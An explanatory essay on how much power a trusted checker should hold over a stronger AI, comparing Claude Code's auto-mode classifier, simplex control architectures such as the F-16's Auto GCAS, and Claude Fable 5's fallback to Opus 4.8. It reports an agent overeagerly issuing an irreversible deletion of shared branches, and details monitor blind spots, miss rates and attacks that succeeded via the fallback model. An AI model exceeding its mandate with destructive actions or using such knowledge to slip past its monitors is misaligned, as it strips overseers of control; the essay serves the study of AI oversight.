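# Final authority, veto, editing or advice: what role to give the trusted component that oversees a stronger AI

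## What a trusted component is and the four roles it can have

A trusted component is a weaker, simpler system that people rely on to check the actions proposed by a very capable AI system. The capable system is called the strong component, and nobody can fully rely on it. The designer has to decide how much power the trusted component has over the proposed actions. Control engineers have dealt with this question for decades in aircraft and other machines. It now also comes up in office work, where AI agents run commands on people's computers without anyone reading each one.

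Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. A user asked it to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base, stored on the programmer's own machine or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

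In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reads a command like this before it runs. The classifier was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse from the agent cannot affect its decision.

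Suppose the classifier finds the deletion dangerous. With final authority, also called deferring to the trusted component, it could write a different command, such as one that deletes only local branches whose work is already in the main version, and the system would run that instead. With a veto, which is the role it has in Claude Code, it could block the deletion but not replace it. With editing, it could remove the part of the command that affects the server and let the rest run. With advice, it could attach a warning and leave the decision to the user or the agent.

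Editing and final authority can produce the same command, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory paper on guardrails for agents, treats both as one operation, substitution. They differ in where the action comes from. An edited command keeps the strong component's choices wherever the editor left them alone, along with any skill or error in them, while under final authority the system discards the proposal.

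Anthropic lists overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions hidden in something the agent read, and the model's own goals as reasons an agent might propose something dangerous. The reason matters less at this stage because the defence in every case is to block the action. Anthropic tuned its classifier on overeagerness and mistakes because it had real examples of those. Research called AI control studies the same four roles for the trusted component, on the assumption that the strong model may be working against its overseers.

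### Grounds for trust

"Trusted" here means only that somebody has a reason to believe the component will not itself do the harm in question. The reason may be a proof, a record of testing, or the component's weakness.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks every action of an agent against a policy written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and its developers proved that the checking procedure agrees with the policy's formal meaning. The proof does not show that the policy is the right one. Formal verification also needs rules that a machine can evaluate exactly. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A machine can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by counting, but a ban on emailing personal information to strangers requires recognising personal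 information, which only a fallible judge can do. For similar reasons, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating proof on parts whose correctness can be specified, such as a safe controller that takes over from the learned one, rather than trying to make a large model the trusted core of a vehicle or robot.

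Where proof isn't possible, designers rely on testing and experience. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists past performance among the things that measurably raise people's trust in automation. Its main example is Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Test pilots trusted it more once they knew that it was 98% reliable. The case for trusting the Claude Code classifier also rests on test results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. The value of such evidence depends on how closely the test resembles the real job, and these testers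 worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them more careless than an engineer would be with a live database.

The third ground for trust is lack of capability. A language model may be too weak to plan a sabotage and hide it, and then one can trust it not to do so, even though nobody can verify the model. This ground takes little effort to establish, and for language models it is often the only one available besides testing. But a designer who wants to catch more danger will want a more capable checker, and each increase in capability weakens the reason for trusting it.

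A component can be trusted without being competent at the task it oversees. On the F-16, Auto GCAS can only roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It cannot fly a mission, and its designers had to prevent it from acting during landings and aerial refuelling, where pulling up would do harm. *LEANGUARD* has a repair function that searches for a permitted action close to the forbidden one. When its developers replayed 252 refusals caused by bad argument values, the search found a provably permitted substitute for 88. In the other 164 cases, the system could establish that the action broke the rules but could not find a substitute.

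A trusted component can also be a poor judge. Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its classifier had let through and found that in most cases the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes), and the classifier took that as permission to overwrite shared history.

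### Usefulness, safety and error

The whole system is measured by its usefulness, which is how much of the intended work it does correctly, and its safety, which is how rarely it carries out a harmful action. Errors by the trusted component lower these measures. A false alarm is an intervention against a harmless action, and a miss is a failure to catch a harmful one.

Ray writes the errors as conditional probabilities. A judge gives each proposed action a score *s* and flags it when *s* reaches a threshold θ. Then

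false-alarm rate α(θ) = P(*s* ≥ θ | the action is harmless)

miss rate β(θ) = P(*s* < θ | the action is harmful)

Raising θ lowers α and raises β. Claude Code's classifier is an example of this trade-off. It first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The fast filter alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, and it missed 6.6% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Adding the review cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine cases.

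The share of blocked commands that are actually harmless also depends on how common dangerous commands are. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 commands, a classifier with the two-pass error rates would block 83 dangerous ones, let 17 through and block about 400 harmless ones. More than four in five blocks would be mistakes, even with a false-alarm rate under half a percent.

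Whether false alarms or missed dangers are worse depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, with a lift door. The door must not close on a person, but it can reopen unnecessarily any number of times because passengers can always take the stairs. On the F-16, false alarms had to be extremely rare. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

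How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback, which is what happens after the system blocks an action. In the branch example, the agent gets the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a mistaken block usually means one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In runs with no user to ask, Anthropic first had the program shut down at that point; under the current documentation, the action stays blocked and the agent continues working. The user's experience would differ a good deal between these two versions even if the classifier's error rates were identical. Blocking works as a fallback for deleting branches because nothing bad happens if nobody deletes them today. When an aircraft is in a dive, doing nothing is dangerous, so the fallback has to be an action.

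Judging a design requires two baselines, the strong component working alone and the trusted component working alone. The pair has to be safer than the strong component alone to justify the check, and more useful than the trusted component alone to justify the risk of using the strong one. Safety by itself is easy to achieve, because a rule that blocks everything lets no harm through and, as Ray notes, can satisfy a formal risk guarantee.

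*LEANGUARD* compares the strong component with and without the check. Across five language models on a customer-service benchmark, agents without the check carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids. With the check they carried out none, and when the agent received an explanation of each refusal, its success at the tasks did not change significantly. A good result can also be due more to the strong component than to the check. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, hostile instructions planted in web pages and files never succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. But they succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the classifier, so it had almost nothing to prevent.

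Auto GCAS would complete no missions on its own, so the trusted-alone baseline is trivial in that case. With language models, using the trusted component alone is a serious alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 is a working coding agent, and a team worried about a stronger model could give Sonnet 5 the job instead.

### Detection, response and the last word

A designer can choose separately how to detect danger, what to do after detecting it, and who makes the final decision, but discussions of oversight tend to treat these as a single question.

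The same detector can serve all four roles. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small programs that run at set moments, including just before a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook at that point can deny the command, ask the user whether to run it, replace its arguments, or add a note for the agent. A script that recognises deletions on a shared server could therefore veto them, refer them to a person, narrow them, or replace them with a different command, all with the same detection code. The user is asked before the command runs, but the note for the agent appears next to the command's result, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

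The response also has to cover what happens when the detector fails. If a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code by default usually goes ahead with the action, unless the user sets an option that makes failure count as a refusal. *LEANGUARD* refuses by default in that situation.

*Soteria* (2026), much like *LEANGUARD*, runs a formally specified check before every action, but its monitor can only block the action, and the agent must then recover by itself. *LEANGUARD* can tell the agent which rule the action broke and give a hint, or repair the action without consulting the agent.

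In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), the measured benefit of a detector depended on how it responded to the problems it found. This detector looks for a different kind of problem, tool results that are wrong but arrive in the expected format, such as a negative price. When it finds one, it attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try, and the agent is free to ignore the note. With these notes, four models completed 28.1% of the tasks on one benchmark, up from 10.9%. In a separate set of controls, the researchers removed the list of tools but kept the warning, and the measured gain disappeared.

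A component that can block an action doesn't always have final authority over it. Claude Code's classifier has a veto over the agent, but the user can look through recently blocked actions and approve one, so for the user its verdict is closer to advice. Some categories are stricter, and a user who wants to send private code or secrets outside has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The classifier's power also changes within a single job. It can refuse to let the agent hand part of its work to a helper agent, but when the helper's report comes back, it can at most add a security warning on top, and the main agent receives the report either way. On the F-16, the pilot can interrupt the recovery or turn the system off, even though the pilot is the one being supervised.

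The choices can be described separately, but they affect each other in use. Ray shows that once a block changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on recorded actions, or on runs without a guard, may not hold for the guarded system. For example, an agent that has just had a deletion refused will try something else, and the designers may never have tested the detector on that action.

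## Final authority: the simplex architecture and its backup controller

Control engineers can keep a machine safe without predicting what its strong controller will propose next. They add a much simpler controller, prove that it can bring the machine out of danger, and let it take over before the machine reaches a state from which it can't be rescued. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for this design, called the simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

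A simplex architecture is attractive because engineers have to verify only the backup controller and the switching, not the strong controller. In commercial aviation, engineers must show that a system meets its safety constraints under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a neural network is often too complex for such a guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the backup and the switching does not get harder as the strong controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work after updating that controller. They add that people should still have some confidence in the strong controller.

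A simplex system has four parts besides the machine. The primary controller is the strong component and does the ordinary work. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The backup controller continuously computes a safe command for the machine's current state. The monitor watches the state and the primary controller's commands for signs of a coming safety violation. The decision logic sends the machine either the primary controller's command or the backup's. A safety filter instead alters the proposed command, but only as far as safety requires.

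### The safe set

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to separate states that break no rule at the moment from states that are safe. The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the system within the rules for all future time. In symbols, a set *C* is safe under a given controller if none of its states breaks a rule and

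*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *C* implies *x*(*t*) ∈ *C* for every *t* ≥ *t*₀

so a system that starts inside *C* never leaves it. The set depends on the controller as well as the machine. A backup that brakes gently has a smaller safe set than one that brakes hard.

For a car driving straight at a wall, one can work the set out by hand. Let *x*₁ be the car's position, with the wall at 0 and positions in front of it negative. Let *x*₂ be its speed towards the wall, and let the strongest possible braking be 1. Stopping from speed *x*₂ takes a distance of *x*₂²/2, and the car has −*x*₁ left. It can stop in time if the distance needed is no greater than the distance left, which rearranges to

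*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0 (for *x*₂ above 0)

At *x*₁ = −10 and speed 4, *h* is 20 − 16 = 4. The car needs a distance of 8 to stop and has 10, so it is safe. At the same position but speed 5, *h* is 20 − 25 = −5. The car now needs 12.5 to stop and has only 10, so a collision is unavoidable.

The backup takes over when *h* falls to a small positive margin. (Hobbs and colleagues state this rule in prose, but the inequality they print for a related example is reversed.) Because a computer decides at intervals, it has to test the state a command would lead to before carrying the command out. Suppose the primary controller keeps commanding full acceleration, also of size 1, from *x*₁ = −10 and speed 4, with a decision every tenth of a second. The first command would bring *h* down to about 2.4 and the second to about 0.7, so the decision logic allows both. The third would make *h* about −1, so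 the decision logic discards it and the backup brakes. The car stops 0.36 short of the wall.

For most real machines, nobody can write down a formula like this one, but the monitor can simulate the backup's path instead. Engineers first identify a small set of states that are clearly safe indefinitely, such as a vehicle at rest in a safe place, an aircraft flying in a clear circle or a spacecraft on an orbit that hits nothing. At each decision, the monitor computes where the proposed command would take the machine and simulates the backup from there. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in one of the safe states, the monitor allows the command. This method needs much less work in advance, but the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise as the path gets longer.

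### Returning control to the strong component

Once the backup has taken over, the decision logic needs a rule for giving control back. An unlatched system gives it back as soon as the monitor's alarm condition clears. Near the edge of the safe set, this can make control switch back and forth, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time on the recovery path or a reset by a human operator.

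In the original simplex architecture, one unsafe command disabled the strong controller until somebody re-enabled it by hand, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is good for safety but may end the mission. Their own design returns control automatically and retrains the strong controller, a neural network, while the backup is in control. During that time the network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out. A simulator works out what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the safe set. The network regains control when a simulation shows that it would not need the backup for some time, or when the machine is well inside the safe set.

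Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. Its backup brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and moves off again. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining steps. They then ran the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it gave a command that would have triggered a takeover from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 steps, presumably because retraining concentrated on the places where the rover got into trouble.

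A smaller experiment in the same work compared two ways of training a network under supervision to balance a pendulum upright. The first replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's and trained the network on the replacement. The second penalised the network for the bad command and ended the run. Networks trained on replacements later produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised networks produced none. A backup that corrects mistakes during training can therefore leave the strong component just as prone to them, and the designers may not notice until somebody removes the backup.

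### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, which F-16s began carrying in autumn 2014, is a simplex system whose primary controller is the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Automated cockpit warnings repeated "altitude" and later "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery three times over the radio. The student was unconscious and could not respond. At about the moment of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

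Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path that its backup, a recovery maneuver, would follow if it began now. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer, and starts the recovery when the path touches the buffered terrain. The recovery stays latched until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priority was critical to the system's acceptance.

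The do-no-harm rules forbid Auto GCAS to act when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot must also be able to start a recovery by hand. The rules against interference require the off switch and a choice between two levels of protection. The normal level has buffers that suit most flying, while the minimum level has thinner ones that give less protection but let pilots fly low without triggering the system.

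Each of these rules means that the system will not prevent some crashes. The designers accepted this because a single false fly-up might have led pilots to switch the system off. Pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because its manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training.

To avoid false fly-ups, the engineers needed to know how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they felt they could wait no longer. After each run they rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers measured the timing as "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available,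 because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The monitor thus has a second and a half to act. Starting the recovery before this window would annoy an attentive pilot, and starting it afterward would be too late. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would lose roughly 1,400 feet over the whole window.

Auto GCAS is strong evidence that final authority can work in a dangerous job, even with people who were ready to reject it. But its problem was unusually well suited to this approach. The ground does not move, and the engineers had a map of it and understood the physics of the aircraft well. Pilots never intend to hit the ground, and a single manoeuvre is enough to prevent it in most situations.

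### Checking the backup's plan instead of proving it safe

Proving a backup safe can be a research problem in itself. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct a trusted backup together with its switching rule for machines with nonlinear dynamics. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) Their design doesn't need the proof and allows the backup to be wrong, because the decision module checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it.

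At every step, the strong controller proposes one command. The backup controller extends this command into a sequence that ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. The decision module then simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

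The safety theorem follows by induction. The machine starts with a plan that is safe for all time, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so the machine has a safe plan to follow at every step. The proof requires the checker and its model of the machine to be correct, but not either controller.

A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result, which they call transparency. The strong controller's command always goes through if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup finds a safe plan starting with that command whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real backups and checkers don't fully meet the last two conditions, so the strong controller loses some control.

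In one simulation, twelve robots on the edge of a circle had to swap places with the robots opposite them. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times and used a stored plan instead. All twelve arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed was 1.7.

A second set of simulations used F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. The backup was a set of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft, and the researchers deliberately used it for larger groups. They compared the networks alone with the same networks under the decision module, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet. The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet.

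| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach with the decision module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three and fifteen aircraft, the backup was unsafe on its own, and the checks made the system safe. With four aircraft, the networks were already safe on their own but forced wide detours. The checks made the system more useful in that case, because the module intervened only when the next command would have left no safe plan, which let the aircraft stay much closer to the strong controller's direct routes.

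The drawback of this method is the computation it requires. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A single processor handling fifteen aircraft in turn could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, while a straight flight across the circle would take nearly two minutes. A late check doesn't endanger anyone, because the stored plan continues, but it takes control away from the strong component. The method also requires a plan that is safe indefinitely before the machine sets off. For the aircraft, that plan was for all of them to fly clockwise circles forever.

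### What caution costs

A safe set that is smaller than it could be makes the backup take over too early. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, measured this effect in a driving simulator in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). The strong component was a learned driving system. The trusted component was a simple obstacle detector that used laser measurements and was guaranteed to find any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* high, where *x* is the distance to the obstacle and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The backup could only stop the car, and the researchers used the detector's guarantee to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time.

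To simulate a driving system that fails to see an obstacle, the researchers replayed commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the strong component alone crashed in all ten runs, and the safety layer prevented every crash. When they moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, where it was harmless, the strong component alone completed all ten routes. With the safety layer it completed only one, because the layer did not take lanes into account and braked anyway. The simulator ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car, which overstates the loss for a car that could set off again, but a needless emergency stop on a road is still a hazard as well as a delay.

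The remedy was to let the safety layer use lane markings detected by the strong component. The safety layer then braked fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane, eased off the throttle for those in the next lane and ignored the rest. The car completed seven of ten routes with no collisions. Successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the strong component alone.

Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on unverified information, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the strong component's lane detector and obstacle detector don't depend on each other's output. The verified component must not use an input that also feeds the strong component's obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and its backup.

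The proof covers a missed obstacle while lane detection works. If lane detection fails as well, sharing makes things worse. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault spreads to the car's final command, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both detectors are faulty, the probability of a faulty command is

separate safety layer: *f*₁

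safety layer that uses lane data: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁)

no safety layer: *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁)

If all three probabilities were one half, these would come to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. So half of the protection would disappear just when the strong component is doing worst. The guarantee does not cover this double failure, and the tests assume correct lane detection. That assumption is somewhat doubtful here because a single neural network produced both outputs, and an unfamiliar scene could spoil both at once even though neither feeds into the other.

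The safety layer can also tell the strong component which constraint its plan would violate and let it try again before the backup takes over, much as *LEANGUARD* explains a refusal to an agent. In a separate simulation with a planner that could accept such constraints, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The proof still holds because the safety layer checks the second plan as strictly as the first, so allowing a retry seems a better tradeoff than trusting the strong component's lane data.

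Another way to reduce needless takeovers is to enlarge the set of states that engineers have proved safe. Verification tools overestimate the range of states a machine might reach, and the errors add up, so the proven set is usually smaller than the set that is actually safe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) extends the proven set while the system is running. When the strong controller is about to take the system outside that set, a program tries to prove that the backup could handle the new state. If the proof succeeds, the state joins the set and the strong controller continues. If it fails, the program looks for a patch to the backup, a short series of commands that provably leads back to known safe states.

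They tested this with a simulated racing car on simplified versions of two Formula 1 tracks. The car needed many new proofs on its first lap and about 40 a lap later, each taking less than a second. Proving a larger area at a time reduced the number of extensions over 15,000 control cycles from 2,945 to 803, but backup takeovers rose from 123 to 268 because attempts to prove a larger area failed more often. A second is a long time at racing speed. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that a machine without enough computing power should switch to the backup at once and finish the proof afterwards, in which case the proof helps only on later laps.

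### When the guarantee fails

A simplex architecture needs a correctly identified safe set, a monitor that acts in time and a backup controller that works from every state in the set. The safety proof covers a mathematical model of the machine, and the real machine can differ from that model.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. It had two backups, a slow one with a larger safe set and a faster one that recovered sooner. Having both let the strong controller drift slightly further before a takeover, 0.44 metres on average, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for either backup alone. The researchers tested the system by injecting faults, such as reversing the strong controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs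 that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never went beyond one metre, even though the monitor looked only a twentieth of a second ahead.

On the physical robot, the same one-step check allowed deviations of up to 11.44 metres. The equations assume that the robot reaches each commanded speed and turning rate at once, which no real robot does. Looking half a second ahead kept the robot within the limit when it had one backup, but with two backups it still broke the limit three times in 43 interventions. At three quarters of a second, the largest deviation was under 0.69 metres. The longer look-ahead makes the backup take over earlier, which makes the system somewhat less useful. The researchers found the right setting by trial, first in a more realistic simulator and then on the robot, so the system's safety in practice depends on testing as well as on the proof.

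The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's state. Crenshaw traced collisions between model cars on a laboratory testbed to the vision system that located the cars. The redesigned vision system applied the simplex idea to itself, and the positions it reported were right at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so other components could stop a car whose position was in doubt.

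Some jobs have no strong backup action. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. No controller can take insulin back out of the body, so the most the backup can do is switch off the pump. The backup has to step in before the harmful dose, because a monitor that waits for low blood sugar will be too late. The researchers' retraining method reduced the number of simulated test runs in which the strong controller gave unrecoverable commands from all 1,000 to none. But they had deliberately trained that controller badly at first, so the result is weak evidence of how much a good controller would gain.

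When several dangers arise at once, their backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also to enter forbidden airspace. If each danger has its own backup, the decision logic may deal with the ground first and let the aircraft enter the forbidden airspace. A single backup that handles both dangers could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. It is also more complicated to verify, which works against Sha's original reason for having a simple backup.

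These difficulties are greater for an agent that works on a company's computers. Nobody has an equation for the states from which a simple program could undo whatever the agent has done. Some parts of the job allow a similar kind of recovery. A file with a tested copy elsewhere can be restored, much as a car with enough room to brake can still stop. An email to a customer is more like the insulin, because the backup controller can't recall it once it has been sent.

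## Handing a flagged request to a weaker language model

Language models can also hand over to a weaker backup. Claude Fable 5 has worked this way since Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, but with extra safeguards. Classifiers check each request, along with any files and search results the model is using, and flag certain subjects. At launch these included cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

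Opus 4.8 therefore had final authority over flagged requests, although a separate system decided which requests those were.

### Compared with a backup controller

As in a simplex architecture, nobody has to show that the strong component would handle a dangerous case well. Anthropic can release a model that would give dangerous help with a virus, as long as the classifiers flag the request and the backup model's answer is acceptable.

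The switch is also latched, so a conversation moved to Opus stays there until the user selects Fable again, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Engineers set the condition for returning control on a machine, but in a chat the user decides, and the user may be the person the safeguard is meant to stop. The protection therefore depends on the classifiers checking again after every return to Fable. If the conversation still contains the flagged message, they may well send it back to Opus.

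Nobody can compute a safe set for a conversation as they can for a car, whose position and speed determine whether it can still brake in time. The danger of an answer about a virus depends on who asked and what they do with it months later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, which are made by growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A drug developer and a poisoner could send identical requests. The classifier uses only the content, so its reliability has to be measured in error rates, whereas a simplex monitor's can be proven.

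Opus also does a different job from a backup controller, which abandons the mission and brakes or pulls up. Opus tries to fulfil the same request that the classifier flagged, and nobody has proved that its answer will be harmless. Anthropic relies on Opus being less able than the stronger model to help with something dangerous, and on Opus's own safeguards, which can still block the request.

Anthropic added the weaker model to make Fable 5 more useful. Safety alone doesn't require a backup, because a chatbot can decline to answer.

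### Taking over in the middle of a task

A simplex monitor tests a command before the machine carries it out, but Fable 5 can send its answer to the user as it writes, so a classifier may flag the answer after the user has received part of it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the system then keeps the text written so far, marks the point of the switch, and has Opus 4.8 continue from there. A late flag limits the harm but cannot undo it, because the user keeps everything Fable 5 had already sent.

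A backup controller needs only the machine's current state, but Opus also needs information about what Fable 5 was trying to do, and some of that can be lost. Developers who manage the switch themselves have to leave out Fable 5's reasoning, because the next request fails if it includes another model's reasoning. They also have to leave out any half-written tool call (a structured command to an outside program), because no program can read it. Opus may then have to continue from a partial plan without the reasoning behind it.

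If several agents share a job, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to Opus 4.8, and the others stay on Fable 5, so a single piece of work can contain parts from both models. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, or the customer has used up its quota, the request is refused. A backup that is sometimes unavailable would be a serious design fault in a flight controller, but here it only means that the user gets no answer.

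Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, gives some idea of how well work split between two models turns out. Its evaluators found that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes after work had begun. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, and science tasks triggered many of the switches, so the handover may not account for the whole gap.

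### Why Anthropic preferred this to refusal

Anthropic says it hands flagged requests to Opus because an answer from Opus is a far better experience for the user than an outright refusal. This matters most when many of the flagged requests are harmless, which Anthropic expected because it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious.

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and with each refusal counted as a failure, so its results compare final authority with a veto on the same flags. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it. On Vals AI's overall index, where flags were rarer, the scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. GPQA probably overstates how much the fallback would help a working scientist, because Opus 4.8 is good at exam questions and a research project is more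 likely to need the stronger model.

One objection is that Opus 4.8 might give a malicious user some help, while a refusal gives none. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. I think a better answer, which holds even if Opus 4.8 could help, is that it was already open to the public, so a user refused by Fable 5 could have asked it the same question directly. That answer is weaker when Fable 5 has already done part of the work, because Opus 4.8 then continues from a point it might not have reached by itself.

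A less capable model is also not necessarily harder to attack. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September successor, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

### The biology safeguards

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because the model had become good at real laboratory problems. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models.

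Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists produced better plans than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the model could make up for expertise an attacker may lack.

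Anthropic estimated that waiting for safeguards that could separate harmless from dangerous biology more precisely would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it launched with almost all biology queries going to Opus 4.8. The fallback made such a broad rule easier to accept, because a student who asked how cells divide still got an answer from a good model instead of the refusal a veto would have produced.

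On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

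A reduction that large could come from a higher threshold, which would also let more dangerous requests through, or from a classifier that better separates harmless from dangerous requests. Anthropic says it did both, moving the boundary closer to the dangerous requests and making the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. The company checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure counts only fallbacks, not misses. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so the classifier still flags some requests that are very likely harmless.

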